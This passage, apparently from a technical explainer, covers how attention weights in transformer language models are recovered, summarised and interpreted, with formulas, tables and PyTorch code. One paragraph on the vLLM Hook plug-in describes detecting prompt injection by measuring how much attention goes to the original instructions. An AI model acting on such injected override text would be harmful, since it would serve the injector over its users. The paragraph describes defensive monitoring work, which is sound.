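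The line that registers `sdpa_mask` is easy to leave out, and the code runs without it. As described above, Transformers then builds no mask. Hugging Face warns that the layers can silently lose their padding, packing and sliding-window limits as well as the causal mask, unless the custom function enforces them itself. (Packing means placing several texts in one sequence, which should not attend to each other.)

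The loss can be partial, which makes it harder to notice. When PyTorch's routine receives no mask, it can still apply a causal one, so the function above would probably keep future positions hidden but remove the window from a sliding-window layer. The test for zero weight on future positions would still pass. Comparing logits with those of an unmodified copy of the model would reveal the error, but only on a text longer than the window.

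Hand-written masks can fail just as silently. Hugging Face describes a common mistake with floating-point masks, which is to write 1 for "attend" and 0 for "ignore". The model adds the mask to the scores, so this raises the permitted scores by 1 and excludes nothing. The correct values are 0 for "attend" and minus infinity for "ignore". A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Causal masking hint* reports that PyTorch's built-in attention module overrides the user's mask if the user doesn't request weights.

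### Why backends disagree in the last digits

All backends evaluate the same formula, but computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice gives 16,777,216, because rounding removes each 1. Adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218. Kernels use different block sizes and divide the work differently among the GPU's processors, so they add the same numbers in different orders.

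The order of accumulation can change even within one backend. Split-KV spreads the keys of one sequence over several processors and then merges the partial results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing it with two kernels that accumulate in the same order, so that a token's output is bitwise identical at any position in a batch.

Rounding the stored weights matters more. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) compared row statistics with a 64-bit reference. The statistics their kernel accumulated at 32-bit precision were three to four orders of magnitude more accurate than those computed from stored 16-bit weights. If a recovered weight and one from eager attention differ in the third digit, the recovered weight may well be more accurate.

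These differences rarely matter for a single pass over a fixed text. During generation, though, two candidate tokens may have almost the same logit, and a tiny difference can then change which one is chosen and so alter the text that follows. It is safer to save the token IDs that the fast backend produced and recover the weights on those than to generate the text again.

### Long texts and serving engines

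Many studies need only a summary of each row, and a kernel can compute some summaries while it runs. Volodichev and colleagues get the share of attention on the prompt by keeping a second running sum over only the prompt positions, rescaling it along with $\ell$, and dividing it by $\ell$ at the end. If the first two tokens of the worked row were the prompt, the share would be $1.135/1.235 = 0.92$. The largest weight in the row is $1/\ell$, here 0.81. The kernel can also accumulate a row's entropy.

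This method doesn't work for column sums, the total weight that a key position receives from many query positions. Each row's contribution has its own scaling factor, which is available only when the kernel reaches the end of the row. The kernels for column sums therefore compute the scores a second time, using the stored log-sum-exp.

These kernels were built to detect answers that the context doesn't support. Computing the statistics for every head of Qwen3-8B added 16 percent to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4 percent at 35,000. In one example, with 785 response tokens in a text of about 7,200, the kernels used 23 MiB of extra memory, compared with 2.1 GiB for storing the weights. They don't yet support sliding windows or soft-capping, so they don't work with many current models.

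A cruder compromise is to run standard attention in the layers under study and a fused kernel in the rest. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does this for models that process images and text, and mainly caches weights from layers 11 to 20.

Companies usually run models in a serving engine, a program that handles requests from many users at once. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, the kernel depends on the model. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) used a FlashAttention backend for Qwen3.5, but Gemma 4 and gpt-oss needed a different one because of their head sizes and attention sinks.

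Capturing queries and keys avoids dependence on any one kernel. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that does this for the heads listed in its configuration file. In the paper's example, the file lists 41 heads of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, and the plug-in saves the query for only the last token. An analysis step then recomputes those heads' weights and measures how much attention goes to the original instructions. A low share may indicate that the input contains text meant to override them. For speed, vLLM replays recorded sequences of GPU operations, called CUDA graphs. Ordinary PyTorch hooks don't run during a replay, so the plug-in includes its capture step in the recording.

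A serving engine also makes captured data harder to track. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes another capture tool for vLLM, notes that requests join and leave a running batch, and that the engine reuses their slots and splits long prompts over several steps. A query in the third step attends to keys from the first two, so capturing only one step gives an incomplete row. The tool also relies on undocumented vLLM internals, so an update to the engine could break it.

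### Shared keys and sliding windows

When a layer departs from the textbook design, the recovered weights also need to be interpreted in light of that design, and recent open-weight models depart from it in several ways. The table draws on the reports on Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, as well as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *ZGCM-1* (2026), Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) and DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026).

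| Model | Attention layers | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 with a 128-token window, 18 full | Sink logit in every head |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Windowed and full layers | Sink logit |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 35 with a 512-token window, 7 full | 18 layers share keys and values with other layers |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 39 with a 2,048-token window, 13 full | Gated attention |
| ZGCM-1 | 27 with a 128-token window, 5 full | Gates in the windowed layers |
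| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Three in four linear, one in four sparse | |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2 windowed, 38 with a window plus selected keys | Layers share keys and selections |

Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, changes the meaning of a row the least. Each query head still has its own row, but the heads in a group use the same value vectors, so their outputs before the output projection can differ only if their rows differ. gpt-oss has 64 query heads for 8 key-value heads, and Muse Glimmer has 32 for 2, so changing a single key in Muse Glimmer changes the rows of 16 heads.

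The three larger Gemma 4 models reuse keys as values in their full-attention layers. The QK and OV circuits therefore share a projection, so training can't adjust a position's key without also affecting the information it passes on. In the smaller E2B and E4B models, some layers take their keys and values from another layer, so a researcher looking for a layer's own keys may find none.

In a layer with a sliding window, a query position can attend only to the most recent positions, so its weights on anything farther back are always zero, regardless of the text. Once a text is longer than the window, later positions can't attend to the first token. Earlier text can still influence them indirectly, through the positions in between.

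Adjacent layers may have very different rows of attention weights because their attention windows differ. In Gemma 3 4B, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), layer 5 has a window of 1,024 tokens and layer 6 covers the whole text. The model also lets positions within an image attend to each other in both directions, so some weights on later positions are correct.

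Averages over layers depend on this mix. In *AnchorCredit* (2026), researchers ran 1,024 fixed responses through Gemma 4 E4B and used its attention to rank associations. Their agreement score was 81.5 percent with the first two full layers, 87.7 percent with the last two and 93.4 percent with all seven. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of averaging more layers.

### Sink logits and gates

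gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 add a learned number for each head, a sink logit $z$, to the softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{z} + \sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}$$

This has the same effect as an extra position with a score of $z$ and a value vector of zero. With a sink logit of 3, the denominator of the worked row grows from 24.80 to 44.89. The weights become 0.45, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, which sum to about 0.55, and the head output shrinks by the same factor. OpenAI says the purpose is to let a head attend to no tokens.

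Dividing such a row by its sum restores the standard softmax weights but hides how strongly the head acted, so the sum is worth recording separately. It equals $1/(1 + e^{z - \text{LSE}_i})$, where the log-sum-exp covers only the real positions, and it rises with the scores. Because the sink logit gives the scores a fixed reference point, adding 10 to every score would raise the sum from 0.55 to more than 0.9999, whereas the same change has no effect in standard attention.

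A gate on the head output has a similar effect, but it can't be detected from the attention row, which still sums to one. In the windowed layers of ZGCM-1, the model multiplies each coordinate of the attention output by a number between 0 and 1 before the output projection. If the gate were 0.1 in every coordinate, a weight of 0.81 would contribute only 0.081 of its value vector. Real gates vary between coordinates, so a researcher can't fold them into the attention weights and has to capture them as well. The check that weights times values equal the head output works only on the output before the gate.

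### Selected, compressed and missing keys

Sparse attention adds a small scoring network, the indexer, which selects the keys before the softmax. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the indexer scores blocks of four tokens and keeps up to 512 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, plus any tokens in the last incomplete block. On a text of 262,144 tokens, more than 99 percent of the last row of the attention matrix is zero because the indexer did not select those tokens. The main attention never computed their scores, so their zeros don't show how well the head's query matched them.

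Recomputing the row from all queries and keys with an ordinary causal mask would give weights that the model never used. Recovering the correct weights also requires the indices of the selected keys. Qwen Team first trained the indexer to imitate the combined attention of the layer's heads, so a key that matters to only one head may be less likely to be selected.

DeepSeek-V4 merges groups of neighbouring tokens into compressed entries and attends to those, together with a window of uncompressed recent tokens. Most weights in an attention row therefore fall on compressed entries rather than single tokens. In one of the model's two layer types, each compressed entry draws on two adjacent groups. A weight of 0.3 on a compressed entry can't be divided among its tokens, because the proportions in which they were merged differ for every coordinate of the vector.

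In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers build their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, but their window keys come from their own layer. A long-range weight in layer 35 therefore applies to a position's representation at layer 20. Some layers also reuse an earlier layer's token selection, so two layers that attend to the same distant tokens may not have selected them independently.

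Three out of four layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have no attention weights to recover. They use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that summarizes the text so far in a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size. With vectors written as columns, each new token updates it as follows:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old summary is kept, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new token changes it. *TokenGate* (2026) prunes tokens using a bias on attention scores, but it could not apply that bias to the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-2B because those layers have no attention scores.

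Expanding the recurrence does give something that resembles a row. The output $y_t$ is a sum of earlier value vectors, each with its own coefficient:

$$c_{tj} = \beta_j\, k_j^{\top} A_{j+1} \cdots A_t\, q_t, \qquad A_n = \alpha_n (I - \beta_n k_n k_n^{\top})$$

These coefficients can be negative, and they don't sum to one. Each also depends on every token between $j$ and $t$, since later tokens can overwrite what an earlier one stored. The value vectors mix neighbouring tokens, because a short convolution precedes the recurrence. A heat map can show $c_{tj}$, but its entries are not shares of a total, and measures that assume a probability distribution, such as attention entropy, don't apply.

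## What the statistics of a row show

On a text of 1,000 tokens, the heads of Llama-3.1-8B produce about a million rows. Nobody can look at them all, so researchers reduce each row to one or two numbers, each of which captures only one property of the row.

### How concentrated a row is

The simplest measure is the maximum weight, which is 0.81 in the worked row. A value near 1 means the head attends almost entirely to one position. A lower value is harder to interpret, because the maximum is the same whether the rest of the weight lies on one other position or on a thousand.

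Attention entropy takes the whole row into account:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when all the weight is on one position and $\ln n$ when $n$ positions share it equally. Its exponential, $e^{H}$, is the effective number of positions, since $n$ equal weights give $n$. In the worked row, the four terms are 0.17, 0.24, 0.13 and 0.13, which add to 0.67 nats, or 2.0 effective positions. Some researchers instead use $1/\sum_j a_{ij}^2$, which depends more on the largest weights and gives 1.5 for the same row, so a reported "effective number" is ambiguous without its formula.

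Because of the attention sink, researchers often drop the first position and rescale the others to sum to one. This changes every statistic of the worked row:

| Statistic | All four positions | First position dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Entropy | 0.67 nats | 0.98 nats |
| Effective number of positions | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Mean distance | 2.7 positions | 1.4 positions |

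The effect is larger in real models. For LLaMA-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an average entropy of 1.21 nats with the first token and 2.61 without it, or about 3.4 and 14 effective positions. The same heads therefore look selective if the first token is included and fairly diffuse if it is not.

If $p$ is the weight on the first token and $H_{\text{rest}}$ the entropy of the rescaled remainder, the entropy of the full row is

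$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

For the worked row, the entropy is 0.49 + 0.19 × 0.98. Nearly three quarters of it comes from the split between the first token and everything else, and only the last term depends on how the head divides its remaining weight among the other words. It is better to report $p$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ separately.

The formula holds for single rows but not for averages. LLaMA-8B puts an average weight of 0.708 on the first token, and inserting 0.708 and 2.61 into the formula gives 1.37 nats instead of 1.21. The two values differ because the weight on the first token varies between rows and heads.

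### Where the weight lies

Entropy would stay the same if the four weights in the worked row swapped places, so researchers often compute the mean distance, $\sum_j a_{ij}(i-j)$, to find out whether a head attends to nearby or distant text.

The first token distorts this measure even more than it distorts entropy, because it is the farthest position. If a head at position 1,000 puts 0.7 of its weight on the first token and 0.3 on the token at position 999, the mean distance is about 700, even though the head puts no weight on the token 700 positions back. The share of weight within a fixed window, such as the last 100 tokens, doesn't have this problem.

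That share is one case of a more general measure, the total weight on a chosen set of tokens. This measure is useful when a researcher already has a hypothesis, such as that a head attends to the user's instructions. The total depends on the size of the set. An even row of 1,000 positions puts 10 percent of its weight on any 100 of them, so a share of 12 percent on those 100 would hardly show a preference.

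In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) used several such sets to compare 26 language models of about 7 billion parameters, trained on the same data but with small design differences. On 100 long documents, they measured the share of weight on the first 100 visible tokens and on the 100 tokens just before the current one. They also planted a sentence, the "needle", in the documents and measured the weight on it. Models with more weight on the first 100 tokens tended to do better on long-text benchmarks ($R^2 = 0.38$). When measured at the end of the prompt, the weight on the needle correlated at most slightly with benchmark scores, although it looks like the more relevant measure.

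### Template scores

Researchers looked for recurring attention patterns before they had standard scores for them. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) surveyed the heads of BERT, a model without a causal mask. Some heads attended to the previous or next token, others to separator tokens, and others spread their weight over the whole sentence. Some connected verbs with their direct objects.

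A template score makes this kind of sorting automatic. The researcher writes down a matrix $T$ with a 1 in every cell where the hypothetical head would put its weight and a 0 elsewhere, and then measures how much of the actual weight falls on those cells. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module* includes three templates. On the sequence A B C A B C, with positions numbered from 1, they mark these cells:

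| Template | Query position → key position |
|---|---|
| Previous token | 2→1, 3→2, 4→3, 5→4, 6→5 |
| Duplicate token | 4→1, 5→2, 6→3 |
| Induction | 4→2, 5→3, 6→4 |

An induction head attends from the second A, at position 4, to the B at position 2, because that B followed the first A. If a head puts weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on the three induction cells, its induction score, also called its prefix-matching score, is their average, 0.8.

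By default, TransformerLens would give this head a score of 0.4. It divides the weight on the template's cells by all the weight in the pattern, including the rows of the first A B C, where induction is impossible because no token has occurred before. Even a perfect induction head would score only 0.5 on this sequence. Scores from different tools are therefore comparable only if the tools use the same denominator.

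An option excludes the sequence-start token from the comparison. If a head puts its weight on that token whenever it finds no match, this keeps those rows from lowering the score. But the option can also give too high a score to a head that does almost nothing. A head would get a perfect score if it put 0.99 of its weight on the start token and 0.01 on the induction cell in every row that has an induction cell, and all of its weight on the start token in the other rows.

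The standard input for identifying induction heads is a repeated sequence of random tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined them as heads that show both prefix matching and copying (raising the logit of the attended token) on such sequences. Across 34 models, they found that induction heads form during a short phase early in training, at the same time as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

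In normal prose, a head could attend to the right token merely because it is a common word or the subject of the sentence. Random tokens remove these cues. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes a typical procedure, which draws 50 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeats them four times, and averages the score over five such sequences. In Llama-3-8B, about 3 percent of heads (roughly 30) scored at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98.

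Several details of the sequence affect the result:

- The target is always at the same distance, two positions back in A B C A B C. A head that attended two positions back regardless of the words would get a perfect score. With 50 tokens the distance is 49, and a purely positional head is much less likely to match it by accident. Varying the length of the repeated block removes the doubt.
- With more than two copies, a token has several valid targets. If a head divides its weight equally between two of them, 0.45 each, it scores 0.9 or 0.45 depending on whether the template includes both.
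- The kind of token matters. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports scores for SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text. Random speech tokens, random text tokens and mixtures picked out similar heads, but the strength of the scores differed.

A prefix-matching score uses only the attention pattern, so anti-induction heads also pass. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) adds a copying score, calculated from the head's parameters, to test the other half of the definition of an induction head. Establishing that a head matters to the model's output requires an experiment in addition to these scores.

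### Retrieval scores for long texts

A head that copies a fact from 50,000 tokens back has no fixed template, because the fact can be anywhere. Researchers instead plant a fact, called the needle, in a long irrelevant text, ask a question that the needle answers, and record the weights while the model generates the answer. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head retrieves a token if, at the step when the model generates that token, the head's largest weight falls on the same token in the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head retrieves. In a simplified example in *When Long Helps Short* (2025), a head retrieves 13 of the 17 words in the answer and scores 0.76.

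Heads with high scores are rare. *DySCO* (2026) reports that fewer than 5 percent of all heads are retrieval heads, though the figure depends on the score threshold, which varies widely between papers. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) counts every head with a score of at least 0.01, whereas "When Long Helps Short" uses 0.1 to compare common retrieval heads.

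The retrieval score counts only the largest weight, so it can miss a head that retrieves consistently. A head that puts 0.5 of its weight on the first token and 0.45 on the correct word at every step has a retrieval score of zero. The score also requires literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this can exclude heads that find a relevant passage which the model then paraphrases or reasons about. It proposes selecting heads by the total weight between the question and the relevant passage. This avoids both problems but needs texts with the relevant passages labelled.

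A low score can also reflect a weak model. Bertsch and colleagues found very low retrieval scores across their 26 models and suggest that the models may have been too early in training for the method to work.

### Separating position from content

A head may attend to the previous token because it is close or because of what it contains, and a single row doesn't show which. A positional kernel estimates how the head would distribute its weight if every position had the same content.

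The method treats each key as the sum of a part that depends only on the position, $p_j$, and a part that depends on the content, $c_j$. The exponential in the softmax then becomes a product:

$$e^{s_{ij}} = e^{\,q_i \cdot p_j/\sqrt{d_k}} \times e^{\,q_i \cdot c_j/\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The kernel is the softmax of the positional scores alone. In the worked row, the scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 might be the sum of positional scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and content scores of 3, 0, −2 and −3. The kernel would then be 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, which strongly favors nearby positions. But the content scores outweigh the positional scores, so the captured row has a weight of 0.81 on the sequence-start token, the farthest position.

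A researcher can estimate $p_j$ by running the model on several hundred texts and averaging a head's keys at each position. If the average content is the same at every position, the averages differ only in their positional part. They also contain a constant, but the softmax cancels it. The first few positions violate the assumption because of the attention sink, so researchers usually leave them out.

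In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, most kernels have one of three shapes: a sharp peak on the last few tokens, a slow decline with distance, or a nearly even spread. The shape gives information that a template score doesn't. For example, three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, but two favour recent copies and the third has an almost flat kernel. The known induction heads in the middle of the model also have nearly flat kernels, as one would expect of heads that match tokens at any distance.

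The split works best in the first layer of models like GPT-2, which add a position vector to each token at the start. In later layers, the residual stream can contain positional information that depends on the text, such as which sentence the token is in. Rotary embeddings make position act on the query and key together, so a kernel depends on both and is only an approximation.

### Entropy grows with length

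If the scores in a row differ by at most $\Delta$, no weight can exceed $e^{\Delta}/n$, and the entropy is at least $\ln n - \Delta$. A longer text therefore eventually raises the entropy, even if the head scores tokens the same way. The earlier row with one score of 3 and 999 scores of 0 has about 960 effective positions, compared with 2.0 for the worked row. *DashAttention* (2026) calls this growth in entropy dispersion and notes that a softmax over only the $k$ highest scores avoids it, because its entropy can't exceed $\ln k$.

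*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a 345-million-parameter model trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. The queries were the same 16 final tokens each time, and only the amount of earlier text increased. The average entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000.

A common correction is to divide the entropy by $\ln n$, its largest possible value. Here the corrected figure still rises, from 0.49 to 0.64, so the correction doesn't make rows of different lengths comparable. It is safer to compare rows at the same position, as Bertsch and colleagues did when they measured entropy at positions 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000 in every model.

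This growth in entropy can reduce accuracy. When Hu and colleagues sharpened the softmax for later positions, the entropy increase at 32,000 tokens fell by about half, and accuracy on a task with several planted facts rose from 4 to 97 percent. But stable entropy doesn't guarantee that the weight is in the right place. They also compared two sparse designs that attend to a limited number of text blocks, Native Sparse Attention and HiLS. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, entropy changed by only 0.31 nats in one and 0.20 in the other. At 64,000 tokens, Native Sparse Attention ranked the block with the planted fact first in at least one layer for 10 percent of prompts, compared with 98 percent for HiLS.

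### Entropy is not distance

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, compared tokens within the same answer. Later tokens have more positions to attend to, so the comparison had to account for length. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems, and measured the attention entropy of each token in the answers, mostly in layer 20. They called the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy "anchors" and the 20% with the highest "explorers".

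To check that these groups did not just reflect length, they were formed in four ways: with entropy divided by $\ln n$, with raw entropy, with raw entropy for only the first 512 tokens of the answer, and with the entropy of the 256 largest weights, rescaled to sum to one. In all four cases, anchors needed fewer positions than explorers to accumulate a given share of the weight. This is nearly true by definition, since entropy and the number of positions needed both measure how concentrated the weights are.

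With raw entropy, explorers attended much farther back than anchors. The gap shrank when Li and colleagues restricted the comparison to the first 512 tokens, and it was small when they used only the 256 largest weights. When they divided entropy by $\ln n$, anchors attended slightly farther back than explorers. Much of the apparent link between high entropy and distant attention therefore came from text length. Entropy doesn't determine distance, since a row can be concentrated on one word 5,000 tokens away or spread evenly over the last 50.

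Learning only from anchors was stable, while learning only from explorers collapsed in five of eight runs. Attention entropy correlated only weakly (−0.19) with the model's uncertainty about the next token, so the two should not be confused.

### What averages hide

Li and colleagues averaged the weights of all heads in the layer before they computed entropy. If one head puts all its weight on "cat" and another on "the", each has an entropy of zero, but their average row has an entropy of 0.69 nats. With 32 heads that each put all their weight on a different position, the average row would have 3.5 nats. A high value for an explorer could therefore mean that each head spreads its weight over many positions or that each concentrates on a different one. Computing entropy for each head and then averaging avoids this ambiguity, but an average of 2 nats can still come from a layer where half the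 heads are at 0 and half at 4.

Averaging patterns over texts shows positional behaviour more clearly than behaviour that depends on content. An induction head attends to different positions in different texts, so its average pattern is blurred even if every row is sharp. A previous-token head stays sharp in the average because it attends to the same relative position every time.

A head's average entropy over many texts may not match its entropy on any one of them. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided heads in Llama-3.1-8B into "rigid" ones, whose entropy stays below 0.00001 nats, and "dynamic" ones, whose entropy fluctuates. The same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another. To save computation, they measured entropy on a condensed matrix built from the largest and smallest coordinates of the queries and keys in each segment of text. Using these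 extremes probably makes the softmax sharper than in the real rows, so the threshold doesn't apply to ordinary attention weights.

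## From attention weight to information moved

Entropy, distance and template scores use only the attention weights. But a head adds weighted value vectors to the residual stream, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. The weights also don't show where the information originally came from, because after a few layers the vector at a position no longer depends only on the word there.

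### The length of the value vector

In the worked row, the sequence-start token had a weight of 0.81 and "the" had 0.11. Suppose the four value vectors have lengths, or norms, of 0.1, 2, 1 and 1:

| Token | Weight | Value norm | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| sequence start | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| the | 0.11 | 2 | 0.22 |
| cat | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| sat | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

With only 11 percent of the attention, "the" adds by far the longest vector to the sum.

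*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) introduced this calculation as norm-based analysis. The method measures each value vector's length after the output projection, because the projection can lengthen vectors in some directions and shrink them nearly to zero in others.

The method helped explain a finding by Clark and colleagues that many BERT heads put large weights on the separator token, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Using the same 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's value vectors have small norms, which tend to be smallest where its weights are largest. The rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary words. A head that puts a large weight on a separator is therefore probably doing very little.

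BERT also takes less information from common words, but the attention weights don't show this. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its value norm but only 0.06 with its attention weight. In a German-to-English translation model, weighted norms matched words with their translations more accurately than weights did.

For ordinary words in BERT, the correction is usually moderate. The standard deviation of the norms within a head averaged 22 percent of their mean, so a word with three times the attention weight of another probably also adds the longer vector.

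### The direction of the value vector

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and norms don't show this. The contribution weights that Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose take direction into account. If $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ after the output projection, and $o_i$ is the output at position $i$, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

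The three factors in a contribution weight are the attention weight, the norm of the value vector relative to the output, and the alignment between the value vector and the output. The contribution weights for an output sum to one, but an individual weight can be negative or greater than one. A negative weight means the vector at that position points against the output and makes it smaller.

Here is the worked row again, with two-number value vectors that have the norms given above:

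| Token | Weight | Value vector | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| sequence start | 0.81 | (0.1, 0) | 0.304 |
| the | 0.11 | (2, 0) | 0.824 |
| cat | 0.04 | (0, 1) | 0.024 |
| sat | 0.04 | (−1, 0) | −0.152 |

The output is about (0.26, 0.04). "Cat" and "sat" have equal weights and norms, but "cat" is nearly at right angles to the output, while "sat" points almost directly against it. Such cases are common in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The cosine between value vector and output averages about 0.01, so vectors that oppose the output must be nearly as common as those that support it.

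The output $o_i$ can be the output of one head or of the whole layer. If it is the layer's output, the contributions sum to one over all heads and positions together, so they also show how much each head added. Attention weights can't show this, because each row of a head's weights sums to one even if the head's output is negligible.

The tensors from the earlier capture are enough to compute contribution weights. In this code, `A`, `v` and `z` belong to one text, without the batch index, and `W_O` has the indices head, head coordinate and model coordinate:

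```python
o = torch.einsum("qhd,hdm->qm", z, W_O)      # layer output, without bias
u = torch.einsum("qm,hdm->qhd", o, W_O)      # output seen from each head
c = A * torch.einsum("qhd,khd->hqk", u, v)
c = c / o.pow(2).sum(-1)[None, :, None]      # head, query, key
```

Summing `c` over heads and key positions should give 1 for every query position. The second line saves memory by projecting the output back to each head's coordinates, which gives the same dot products as projecting every head's value vectors to the full width of the residual stream. For Llama-3.1-8B on 8,192 tokens, the full-width projection would take about 2 GB per layer, while projecting back to 128 coordinates per head takes a thirty-second of that.

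### Testing contribution weights by removing tokens

If a measure identifies the important tokens, removing those it ranks highest should damage the model most, and removing those it ranks lowest, least. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. For each head, they averaged a token's score over all the positions that could attend to it. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity (lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better).

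The experiments compared four measures: the raw attention weight, the weight times the value norm, that product divided by the norm of the layer output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. On mathematics problems, raw weights were worst at identifying important tokens and contribution weights were best, for every model and removal rate. Adding alignment brought the largest improvement. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on question-answering tests at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined what to remove.

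These tests left attention sinks in place. In a separate test that allowed their removal, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. Deleting tokens by contribution weight did more gradual damage because the sinks ranked lower. But a low contribution doesn't mean a token is safe to remove. Qwen3-8B relies on several sinks. Most measures ranked some of them as unimportant, and the model's performance dropped early when they were removed.

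A regression on LLaMA-3.1-8B shows which factors account for the differences between contribution weights. The figures are shares of variance explained ($R^2$):

| Factors | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight × relative norm | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × alignment | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm × alignment | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For later tokens, the attention weight alone explains less than half of the variance in the contribution weight, while attention weight and alignment together explain most of it. All three factors would explain all of it, because the contribution weight is their product. The regression therefore describes how the factors vary, and the evidence that the contribution weight identifies important tokens comes from the removal tests.

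The first token is a special case. In LLaMA-8B it receives 0.708 of the attention but makes only 0.142 of the contribution, partly because its value vector is short and tends to oppose the others. In the 1B model the figures are 0.632 and 0.243. The paper gives the same figures for the 3B model as for the 8B model, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

A contribution weight measures a vector's share of the layer output, not its effect on the model's answer. A vector could make up 60 percent of the output and have no effect because later layers don't use its direction. Even 2 percent could be enough to change the answer if the vector points in the direction that separates the two most likely next tokens.

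### How much attention adds to a position

A layer adds its output to the vector already in the residual stream, so even the largest contribution to that output may be a small part of what the next layer receives. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the resulting vector comes from other positions. They split the vector after the attention step into a part from the position itself and a part from all other positions. The context-mixing ratio is the norm of the second part divided by the sum of the two parts' norms.

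The estimate depends heavily on what the calculation includes:

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual stream counted as half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

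When the whole calculation is included, on average more than 80 percent of a position's output comes from the position itself, though from the attention weights alone nearly all of it seems to come from other positions. The share from other positions ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent across individual positions in BERT. Deeper models had a smaller share per layer, with 15 percent in BERT-large compared with 37 percent in BERT-tiny.

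Both models rescale the residual stream after adding the attention output to it. Most current language models rescale it before attention instead, so the last row of the table doesn't apply to them directly. The general point still applies because they also add the attention output to an existing vector.

### Attending to a position is not attending to its word

Even a small amount of mixing accumulates over many layers. It also affects the value vectors, because each layer computes them from a residual stream that already contains information from other tokens (*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, 2026).

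*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) traces this mixing in a simplified model. At the start, the residual stream at each position is the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. After one head copies from another position, the sum has four terms. The second head copies from a position that has also received information, so the sum then has eight terms, four for tokens and four for positions. A third head that attends to this position could use any of the eight. Its attention weight doesn't show which ones it uses, because that depends on the QK and OV circuits.

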